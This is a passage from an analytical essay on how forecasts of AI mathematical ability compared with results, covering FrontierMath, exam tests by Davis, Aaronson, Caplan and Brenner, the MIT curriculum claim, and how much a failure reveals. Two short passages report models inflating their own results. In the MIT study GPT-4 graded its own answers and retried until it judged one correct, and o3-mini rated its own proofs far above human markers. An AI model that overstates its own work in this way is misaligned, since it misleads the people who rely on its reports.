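A forecaster who said in 2022 that AI would almost certainly not win gold by 2025 was therefore badly wrong by one standard and right by another. The standards may differ on who marks the solutions, whether the system must be public, how long it may work or what form the problems take. Such conditions are sensible because they stop a company from claiming success by its own criteria. But for judging what AI could do in July 2025, the solutions matter more than whether they satisfied a rule written years earlier.

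Strict conditions can't explain every late date, though. The same Metaculus page listed a question on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, with a median forecast of July 2031. AI solved Navier–Stokes three months after that forecast. Even if the question requires a long wait for official recognition, that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost five years. Only 22 people had answered, but their median was far earlier than the 2054 that AI researchers had given 18 months before.

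### Two forecasts of FrontierMath

FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison because two groups forecast scores on the same benchmark. Respondents to the AI Digest survey appear to have been almost exactly right about 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expected much slower progress.

AI Digest's question concerned the original version of what are now Tiers 1 to 3, on which the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Todd gives 94% as the record in September 2026 without naming the tier. The record on Tier 4 that month was 97.6%, so his figure almost certainly refers to Tiers 1 to 3, in the version that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

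| Forecast | Made in | Target date | Forecast score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, before o3 | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | About 11% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, after o3 | Late 2024 and January 2025 | End of 2025 | About 51% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, all respondents | Late 2024 and January 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd, as a member of LEAP | From August 2025 | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
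| Todd, as a member of LEAP | From August 2025 | 2030 | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |

The 40% median forecast seems less impressive than its closeness to the result suggests, because it combined two errors in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3's 24% had passed the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began. If more people had answered before the announcement, the overall median would have been too low.

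The later group judged the pace of progress quite well despite its 10-point error. Its members started from the 24% that OpenAI had measured for o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%. The group's forecast of 51% was a rise of about 1.2 logits from 24%, and the same rise from 18.7% gives 43%. Most of the group's error therefore came from the mismatch between the two ways of running the test.

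Of the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question, 132 also gave a usable 80% credible interval, and 76.5% of these intervals contained the result. That is close to 80%, but it isn't strong evidence of good calibration because all the intervals were for the same result. The figure mainly reflects how many people had allowed for a score near 40%. If the best score had been 60%, the same intervals might have looked badly overconfident.

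LEAP asked for forecasts over a longer period. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, though he calls his forecasts rushed. AI had passed that figure by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 the score was far outside the range he had considered plausible. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, so most of the other members must have done even worse.

Todd's two forecasts also don't fit together well. Going from o3's 24% to 32% by the end of 2026 is a rise of about 0.3 logits a year, but going from there to 97% by the end of 2030 requires more than 1 logit a year, over three times the pace. Todd gives no reason to expect slow progress followed by fast progress. It is more likely that he was thinking in percentage points, which he admits misled him in his early forecasts. Converting both numbers to logits would have quickly shown that at least one of them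 needed changing.

Forecasters were wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, as well as FrontierMath. Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average among the experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader of that announcement argued that it misreports the answers to this question. Whether or not that reader is right, the 23% can't count as a failed forecast about mathematics, because the scenario is much broader than AI saturating FrontierMath. A person could consistently expect AI to saturate FrontierMath within a year and give this scenario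 a low probability.

### Why the two groups differed

AI Digest's readers did not necessarily understand AI better than LEAP's experts, whose credentials look stronger. AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and of these, 80% had five years or less. LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, ETH Zürich and other universities worked on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the study that describes LEAP.

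AI Digest's respondents also expected much faster AI progress in general than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time. Half of AI Digest's respondents thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers gave an even chance of this happening by 2042. AI Digest's respondents were readers of a newsletter about rapid AI progress, so they were probably inclined to expect it, and in this period that helped their forecasts.

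But the survey's data don't show that such beliefs made people more accurate. Respondents who expected these machines by 2030 predicted higher FrontierMath scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the survey's five benchmarks. Those who expected the machines later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The optimists gained no advantage in 2025 because the results on several benchmarks were close to what a moderate forecaster expected.

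The groups also forecast different periods. AI Digest asked about the end of 2025, at most 13 months ahead, and most of the error disappeared among people who answered after o3. LEAP's members had to forecast further ahead, into 2026, when scores rose much faster. Their starting point was no worse, since they joined after o3 and could see the 24% score, but they had no reason to expect another jump of the same kind.

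AI Digest's respondents might have missed that jump as well. On Epoch AI's own tests, the best score rose from 18.7% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 logits. If that was a year's progress, the same pace would give about 60% by September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. The survey didn't ask about 2026, and its respondents' good forecast for 2025 is weak evidence that they would have predicted the following year better than LEAP's forecasters did.

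Part of the jump came from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark, which affected 42% of the problems. In the most extreme case, no system could have scored on any of those problems before the correction, and the 40.7% at the end of 2025 would equal about 70% of the sound problems. This surely exaggerates the effect, because many corrections may have been small. Even so, a rise from 70% to 94% in nine months is 1.9 logits, more than twice the previous pace.

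The correction makes LEAP's forecasts slightly easier to excuse, but they were still poor. AI had exceeded Todd's figure of 32% on the original test, with its faults uncorrected, a year before his deadline.

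## Predictions and results on professors' own problems and course exams

Some professors have tested AI on problems they wrote or on exams from their own courses. These tests are much smaller than MATH or FrontierMath, and few of the professors made a forecast precise enough to score. But the tests come close to measuring what most people mean by university-level competence, because someone who teaches the subject chooses the questions and reads the answers.

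### What new problems add and what they cost

A problem that a professor has just written, or has never put online, can't be in a system's training data. The professor can also design it to test a suspected weakness. By reading the whole answer instead of checking only the final result, they can tell whether the system misunderstood the question or only made an arithmetic mistake.

The main drawback is that the scores are imprecise. Suppose a system could solve 70% of all the problems a professor might write. On a test of 20 of them, chance alone could put its score anywhere from 50% to 90%, and many exams have even fewer questions. Marks also depend on the grader, and sometimes on how well the rest of the class did, so it is hard to compare results from two courses or to fit a trend through several.

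### The 105 problems of Davis and Aaronson

In the summer of 2023, Ernest Davis of New York University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems at high-school and college level (Davis and Aaronson, 2023, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*). They ran each problem on two versions of the model. One could send queries to Wolfram Alpha, which does exact mathematics and looks up scientific data. The other could write and run Python programs through Code Interpreter. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time, though the results were not flattering to GPT-4.

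Davis wrote 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems. Most need only high-school or first-year science, but they combine several steps in ways that a student would find tedious. In one, the solver must find where a pendulum's bob lands after its cord is cut mid-swing. He also wrote 53 "Calculation-Free" questions, which people can answer without pencil and paper if they have a map and some general knowledge. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems are more natural and often more advanced. One is to calculate the size of the black hole that the Earth would form if it collapsed.

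They wrote the problems before they had used either plug-in, opened a new chat for almost every problem, and marked the answers by hand, giving some partial credit.

| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram Alpha | Score with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Most of the Calculation-Free questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would earn about 23 marks and the scores are less impressive than they look. The version with Wolfram Alpha got about a quarter of the marks above that level, and the version with Code Interpreter got a little over a third. Twelve of the questions asked whether three American cities, taken in order, run clockwise or anticlockwise on a map. The version with Wolfram Alpha got five of these right, while guessing would get six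 right on average.

Both versions solved a problem about a random point in a 100-dimensional box with sides 100 units long. The task was to find the probability that the point lies less than 1 unit from the boundary. This takes one short formula and doesn't require picturing the box. The point is at least 1 unit from the boundary if all 100 of its coordinates lie between 1 and 99. Each coordinate does with probability 0.98, so all of them do with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133. The answer is therefore about 0.867. The paper gives 0.8647, which comes from a convenient approximation.

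GPT-4 failed to find the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega, both with Wolfram Alpha and with Code Interpreter. The three stars form a triangle. On this scale the Earth is in the same place as the Sun, and from there Sirius and Vega are 157.9° apart. Sirius is 8.6 light years from the Earth and 33.4 from Vega. By the law of sines, the sine of the angle at Vega is sin 157.9° × 8.6/33.4, or about 0.097, so the angle is 5.6°. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 answered 0.005°, about a thousand times too small. With Code Interpreter, it gave no number and said that the angle depends on the time of year because the Earth and Vega both orbit the Sun.

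The systems did best when a single formula was enough, and badly when a person would draw a picture or when a problem needed several different calculations. Eight questions were about what an astronaut on the moon sees during an eclipse. For instance, an astronaut on the far side who looks towards the Earth during a lunar eclipse sees only the ground by starlight, because the moon is in the way. The two versions got two and three of the eight right. Yet both correctly found the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic modulo 2 (about 0.289), a problem that even strong students would find challenging.

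GPT-4 also used its tools badly. It queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without any plug-in. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed eight times to convert it to astronomical units. Davis and Aaronson regarded such "interface" failures as a central obstacle to making GPT a reliable tool for college-level calculation.

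They judged that the systems performed overall like a middling undergraduate, but with strengths and weaknesses unlike those of any human student. They acknowledge that this comparison is a guess, because no students took the test. They also call the absolute scores meaningless, because a different choice of problems would have produced different scores.

A professor's answer key is not automatically more reliable than a benchmark's. Two careful authors still made mistakes in their test of 105 problems. They removed a further problem after discovering that its answer is an open question in coding theory. A year later they noticed that two others had misprints, and that their answer to one of these was too small by a factor of four. On a problem about radioactive decay, GPT-4 accounted for something that Davis had overlooked. None of this changes the scores much.

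### The retest of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and Davis gave it the same problems over the next couple of weeks. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) counted 90 of the 105 answers as right: 24 of 32 Arbitrary Numerical, 48 of 53 Calculation-Free and 18 of 20 Motivated Numerical. The two versions of GPT-4 had got 47 and 53 completely right. Davis now compared the system to a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

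OpenAI dropped plug-ins in April 2024, and as far as Davis knew, no supported version of GPT-4 could use Wolfram Alpha after that. The scores still rose, although the 2023 diagnosis suggested that the next gains would come from better connections between the model and its plug-ins.

Most of the remaining errors were spatial. The model correctly answered the four eclipse questions about the near side of the moon, then gave the same four answers for the far side, where an astronaut can't see Earth. It also calculated that two positively charged nuclei would attract each other.

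The count of 90 is a little high. Davis lists eight wrong answers among the Arbitrary Numerical problems, but he also describes slips on two that aren't on the list. On the pendulum problem, o1-preview had the bob moving downwards when it was swinging up. On problem 20, about when one bank balance overtakes another, it was off by one. Davis may have let the second slip pass because the published answer is awkward, given as 2053 or "more precisely" 31 December 2052. He also tried only three of the twelve clockwise questions but credited the model with all twelve, because it had found a sound general method, treating latitude and longitude as flat coordinates and calculating a signed area. If we count only the 96 problems he ran and mark both slips wrong, the score is 79, or 82%, which still easily supports his verdict.

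A more serious worry is that the problems and answers had been online for about a year. Davis doubts that this played a large part, and the errors support his view. The published paper contains the correct answers to all eight eclipse questions, and a model that had memorised them would probably not have missed half. It could still have memorised answers to other problems. Repeating the test becomes less informative the longer the answers stay online, so ruling out memorisation now requires new problems. Davis suggested some that he didn't test, such as whether the closing loop of a handwritten 6 goes clockwise.

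Neither paper contains a forecast of how the next model would do. Before the first test, Davis and Aaronson thought only that GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha might well be much more powerful than earlier systems. When asked in April 2023 on the podcast AXRP (2023) whether AI would matter for existential risk any time soon, Aaronson replied that he was "not a very good prognosticator", even in his own field of quantum computing. His later public remarks mostly assess what AI could do at the time. In September 2025, a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

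Models have also improved greatly since o1-preview. A system that can solve almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4 would very probably solve nearly all of the numerical problems. Its success on the eclipse questions is less certain, because a high score in research mathematics is only indirect evidence about spatial reasoning.

### Quantum computing and applied mathematics

Aaronson's *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* describes a test he ran two months before the one with Davis. He gave GPT-4, without any tools, the 2019 final from his honours course for advanced undergraduates. To the best of his knowledge, the exam had never been on the public internet. He asked his head teaching assistant, Justin Yirka, to mark GPT-4's answers like any other script.

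GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, which would have been roughly a B. The students averaged 74.4, but many of the weaker ones had dropped the course before the final. GPT-4's score was originally 73, until readers pointed out that Yirka had given full marks for a wrong answer. This marking error changed the score by four points, almost as much as the 5.4-point gap between GPT-4 and the student average.

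GPT-4 got 17 of the 20 true-or-false questions right. Only the verdict counted, so it earned full credit for one answer whose explanation was about a different theorem. It was weakest at calculation. One question asked for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. GPT-4 answered 24, having claimed that 2¹² leaves a remainder of 16. But 2¹² is 4,096, which is 39 × 105 + 1, so the answer is 12. Aaronson suspected that access to Wolfram Alpha would help with such questions, and he and Davis later tested this.

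Michael Brenner has seen a much bigger change in a harder course, Harvard's Applied Mathematics 201. He has taught this graduate class on nonlinear partial differential equations for more than twenty years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*, AI solved 30% to 50% of the problems from the first three weeks in autumn 2023, and could solve the hardest ones when he taught the course again in spring 2025. Brenner was "shocked", so he had evidently expected much less, but he had not published a forecast that we could score.

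The account also lacks a percentage for 2025 to compare with the earlier figure, and it doesn't describe the marking. The best evidence that the change was real is that Brenner changed his course in response. He had always set take-home exams, but he could no longer trust that the answers were the students' own. He also dropped the traditional homework and instead had students invent problems, get a classmate to check them, and test whether one of the better AI models could solve them. The students produced nearly 700 problems.

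Those problems could be very useful to researchers, but they would make a misleading exam. The students were trying to find questions that AI gets wrong, so a low score on their successful questions would show that they were good at finding weaknesses. It would be weak evidence of how AI does on the ordinary syllabus.

### Caplan's bet

The clearest forecast by a professor comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, who predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would earn a C− on his exams. He gives that grade to students who repeat some relevant slogans but show little understanding. Caplan's *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on his latest labour economics midterm, worse than he had expected.

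Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, then challenged him to a bet. Caplan's *AI Bet!* (2023) sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. If it earns an A or A− on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair. Caplan argued mainly from a base rate, reckoning that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.

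Within three months, GPT-4 had taken the midterm that ChatGPT did badly on and scored 73, a clear A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an even chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six exams would be 11%, so he had presumably thought Barnett very unlikely to win. He didn't concede, but he lowered his estimate of his own chance of winning to 10% to 15%, which is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

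At first Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post, which included the answers, so he tested it on a midterm for a course he had never taught. In Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Because the course had no old exams for GPT-4 to learn from, memorised answers were no longer a plausible explanation.

Barnett had also marked GPT-4's answers to the first midterm, from a separate run, and tried hard to copy Caplan's strict style. In Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, the total was 66, only seven points below Caplan's 73. The marks on individual questions differed by 31 points in total, but these differences largely cancelled out. Some arose because GPT-4 gave different answers, such as the correct verdict on a question about student loans in Barnett's run but the wrong one in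 Caplan's. Others came from the marking, as when Barnett gave 9 out of 20 and Caplan gave 15 for very similar answers about trade between American and Mexican workers.

The economist Steven Landsburg got a very different result from the same model in the same week, using questions from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester.

| Exam | Model | Marked by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
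| Caplan, labour economics | ChatGPT | Caplan | 31 out of 100 |
| Caplan, labour economics | GPT-4 | Barnett | 66 out of 100 |
| Caplan, labour economics | GPT-4 | Caplan | 73 out of 100 |
| Caplan, new course | GPT-4 | Caplan | 74 out of 90 |
| Landsburg, second-year economics | ChatGPT | Landsburg | 0 out of 90 |
| Landsburg, second-year economics | GPT-4 | Landsburg | 4 out of 90 |

ChatGPT scored zero, which surprised Landsburg a little because he had expected at least a few right answers (The Big Questions, *ChatGPT fails economics*, 2023). GPT-4 later scored four points (The Big Questions, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, 2023).

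Caplan's marks suggest that the gap may be due to the kinds of questions on each exam. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued, but only 3 out of 10 for working out how the introduction of government licensing would affect mechanics' wages. It would have got a far lower grade on an exam made up entirely of questions like the one about mechanics. A forecast in April 2023 that "GPT-4 will pass undergraduate economics" would have been right at one university and wrong at another.

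Law professors at the University of Maryland have since run a larger test of this sort. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that they gave OpenAI's o3 their spring 2025 finals and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades included three A+s and an A. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. Results on legal essays are a poor guide to performance on physics problems, but the design would suit any department, since the same faculty set and marked the exams and the students provide the comparison.

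### The claim that GPT-4 could ace MIT

In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, by 15 authors including several professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a far more impressive result than any of these. The paper describes 4,550 questions from the exams and assignments of every course that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. With the right prompting, GPT-4, which had earned a B in quantum computing two months earlier, supposedly solved 100% of a test set that excluded questions with images.

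Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the data and found that the perfect score couldn't be right. Ten of the questions could not be solved from the information given, according to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree*, so either the system got those answers from somewhere else or the marking was wrong.

Both explanations had some merit. The researchers had put some solved examples in the prompt before the real question, as Google's researchers did with Minerva. But an example that is nearly the same as the question gives away the answer, and the students found solutions in the prompts. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* recounts that the students saw this as letting ChatGPT cheat its way through MIT.

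The marking was worse because GPT-4 graded its own answers and could try again until it marked one correct. In the grading code, which Tencent Cloud reproduces, GPT-4 compared its answer with the official solution, and the program tried another prompt if GPT-4 judged the answer wrong. Repeated attempts raise scores, especially on true-or-false questions. They also increase the effect of lenient marking. If GPT-4 wrongly accepted one bad answer in ten, a system whose every answer was wrong would still pass 41% of questions within five attempts.

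Giving a model many attempts and counting any success can be a fair way to measure its potential, as it was with Minerva, but it is misleading as an exam result. A forecasting question about when AI would pass every course in an MIT degree could have resolved "yes" in June 2023 if it had required only a published claim by credible researchers. Caplan's bet would have prevented this because the AI gets one attempt at each exam and someone else marks it.

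## What a visible failure shows about competence

The MIT researchers overestimated GPT-4 because they counted any success within several attempts. People can just as easily underestimate a system by counting a single failure. A visible failure is a publicised wrong answer, usually to a problem that people find easy. Critics often argue that anyone who fails such a problem lacks the underlying understanding, so the system's successes elsewhere are shallow and forecasts of its competence are too high.

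Each step needs its own evidence, because someone can accept that the failure happened and still reject every conclusion drawn from it.

### Did the system really fail an easy problem?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4, and models from several companies got it wrong. Anyone can check the answer by looking at the picture and counting, so an obscure marking rule can't explain the errors.

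When a model fails a harder question, the answer key may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A system that solved those 16 correctly would be marked wrong on all of them. Such errors are especially likely in tests like this one, whose makers kept questions that leading models had got wrong, because this method can't distinguish a question that no model can solve from one with a wrong key.

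What a failure shows also depends on which model failed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, whose scores on the strictest measure ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A screenshot of an unnamed chatbot's mistake is therefore very weak evidence about the state of the art, the subject of most of the forecasts.

### Competence and performance

Inferring a lack of understanding from a failure is most convincing when the skill is so basic that many others depend on it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordering tasks, which require little more than comparison and transitivity. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. A model counts as competent only if it succeeds across the whole family of tasks. Even strong models fell short of this standard, although they did reasonably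 well up to a certain level of complexity. Someone who understands transitivity should be able to apply it to a longer chain, so a model that fails on longer chains may be relying on something else.

But people also make mistakes on long chains of steps. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A person who understands addition can still get a column of fifty numbers wrong. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They point out that psychologists use the distinction to discount both successes and failures, while people who study language models almost always use it only to discount successes.

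A model can fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. A language model receives text in chunks, so "strawberry" may reach it as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares a model's mistakes about the letters in that word to a limit of perception, which tells us little about how well it reasons. The way people ask a question can also hide what a model has learned. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports that a model can fail a direct question about language even when the probabilities it assigns to different sentences contain the relevant information.

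One problem in the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, a proof contest for school students, asks for every positive integer k such that the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients for n is divisible by n + 1, whatever n is. For n = 2, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1. With k = 1 their sum is 4, which is not divisible by 3, so k = 1 fails. With k = 2 the sum is 6, which is divisible by 3. The full answer is every even k. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, report that the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only 2 as its final answer. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for putting one answer in a box. QwQ scored zero on the problem anyway, but it had found more than its final answer showed.

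If every failure counts as a slip in performance, no evidence could ever show that a system is incompetent. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly suggests crediting a system with an ability after a failure only if a plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the lack of that ability does. A good explanation should also yield predictions. If chunking causes the letter mistakes, most of them should disappear when someone types the letters with spaces between them. If they don't, the explanation is probably wrong.

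How much a failure on an easy task should worry us also depends on whether people and models find the same things easy. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives a case where they do, comparing them on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for some facts. People got 84.6% right on problems where at least three-quarters of the models succeeded, but only 48.7% where at least three-quarters of the models failed. If a model failed an easy problem in that set, we could reasonably suspect that it would fail many harder ones. We can't infer the same from a failure to count mugs, because models that can't do that reliably can still prove theorems.

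### Right answers with faulty proofs

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a woman called Maha who may be getting around a city by following a rule about right turns. The rule works until someone blocks one of the turns or she is in another city. A person who thinks a system's successes are shallow might have something similar in mind. A model could pass mathematics tests by extrapolating from a pattern in a few small cases, and it would often get the right final answer without understanding why it was right.

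In spring 2025, leading models were doing about as well as top human competitors in contests that check only the final answer, but there was good evidence that they did much worse when they had to write proofs. Petrov and colleagues had 11 reasoning models try each of the six US Olympiad problems four times. They started within hours of the problems' release and added five of the models after the first round of marking. Four former national-level competitors marked the proofs, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks.

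The markers recorded the first serious mistake in each solution, most often a flaw in the logic such as an unjustified step. Models checked small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, and o3-mini repeatedly skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Models made few mistakes in algebra. They were also poor judges of this kind of work. When o3-mini marked the solutions, it gave its own an average of 19.5 points, while the human markers gave them 0.9. Poor marking by a model also spoiled the MIT result.

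Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models were still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough. They were right about the models they tested. But AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 98.2% on the 2026 US Olympiad. AI judges helped mark the 2026 solutions, but people reviewed all of them.

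The rise from DeepSeek-R1's 30% to 98.2% is about 4.8 logits in roughly a year, nearly twice the rise on MATH in the year of Minerva. This figure is approximate because the two contests had different problems. The starting point is also a little unclear. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives just under 5% as the best score by a model released before the 2025 contest, while Petrov and colleagues include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25%, among the models available before the problems came out. Either way, anyone who took the 2025 marking as evidence of a lasting limit would have been badly wrong within months.

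The failure on the Olympiad was a poor guide even to how the same models would do on university-level proofs. For *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) worked with Google DeepMind to write 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam, then marked six models' 576 solutions out of 10. They also marked the same models on the real 2024 Putnam. The table compares the average scores of five models with their scores on the 2025 US Olympiad.

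| Model | US Olympiad 2025 | Putnam 2024 | Putnam-like problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 72% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 19% | 37% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 | 4% | 38% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 5% | 11% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 36% | 56% |

Claude 3.7 earned almost nothing on the Olympiad but well over half the marks on the Putnam-like problems. Some of the difference comes from the marking, because Bieganowski and colleagues followed step-by-step schemes that gave more partial credit than the real Putnam does. Their problems were also somewhat easier than the 2024 Putnam and included no geometry or combinatorics, the latter a well-known weakness of AI. Bieganowski and colleagues also attribute the difference to the contests themselves, explaining that university contests mostly reward creative use of academic topics that models have mastered, while olympiad problems for school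 students often need more originality and less advanced knowledge.

Of the 576 solutions, 46% earned full marks and 15% earned nothing. Many of the rest contained good ideas without a complete proof. For o3-mini, 41% of solutions scored between 2 and 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were mostly either completely right or completely wrong, so when it found an answer it could usually justify it. Bieganowski and colleagues suspect that some models reached correct final answers in mathematical analysis but lost marks for relying on numerical approximations.

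Some of those lost marks may reflect performance more than competence. The markers expected every step, which a student entering a contest would know, but the prompt contained only the problem and did not ask for a full justification. DeepSeek-R1 often gave only a sketch, and nobody checked whether it could have filled in the details if asked.

The results also show why failing an "easy" problem is weaker evidence of low ability in a model than in a student. Each Putnam-like paper had six levels of difficulty, as judged by people, but the models did significantly better at level 4 than at level 3. Bieganowski and colleagues suggest that people may overrate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of remembered knowledge, which models handle well.

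By the end of 2025 it was hard to call the successes shallow, at least in mathematics. The Putnam's official markers gave a DeepSeek system 86% on that December's exam, which would have put it among the top three contestants. Lean verified every step of AxiomProver's proofs of the same problems, so those proofs couldn't have relied on a pattern that merely held in small cases. A system may produce a valid proof without understanding it as a mathematician does, but forecasts about marks or solved problems don't depend on such understanding.

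### How far one failure should move an estimate

Even a real failure in a relevant skill may hardly change a forecast. Suppose a system has answered 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and that before the test every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely (a uniform prior). The estimated chance that it will get the next question right is then the number of right answers plus one, divided by the number of questions plus two, which is 96/102, or 94.1%. If it gets that question wrong, the estimate for the one after falls to 96/103, or 93.2%.

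One failure refutes the claim that a system is always right. Suppose a system has answered all 100 questions correctly, and an observer began with even odds that it is always right or that its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A perfect run is certain in the first case and has a probability of 1/101 in the second, so the observer should now be 99% sure that the system is always right. A wrong answer to the next question reduces this to zero, but the estimated chance of a right answer to the one after that is still 101/103, or 98.1%.

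Hardly any of the forecasts about benchmarks and exams predicted a perfect score. Someone who forecasts a score of 94% expects six wrong answers in every hundred, and some of them may be embarrassing. Wrong answers count against the forecast only if they are more common than that.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are a random sample, but people who share failures have often gone looking for them. A system that is right 99.9% of the time will almost certainly get at least one answer wrong if users ask it 10,000 questions. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts came before a published failure can learn very little from it about how often the system fails.

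How much a failure matters also depends on what it is supposed to show. *Representation in large language models* makes this point about BERT, an early language model that failed some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Those failures become much more significant if the tests are meant to measure BERT's understanding of language in general. Similarly, miscounting coffee mugs is a serious problem for the claim that a system has general human-like intelligence, but almost irrelevant to a forecast of its Putnam score.

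### Humanity's First Exam and the cost of inconsistency

A long list of failures is more informative than a single failure if we know how the researchers compiled it. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted the mistakes into narrow skills, such as counting objects or following simple rules, and wrote new questions for each skill. The final test has 136 families of four questions. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

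The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% under this rule. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. The five best models averaged almost the same, but they had to be right 16 times in a row. With 97% accuracy and independent errors, the chance of that would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the models were much more consistent than if their errors had been independent.

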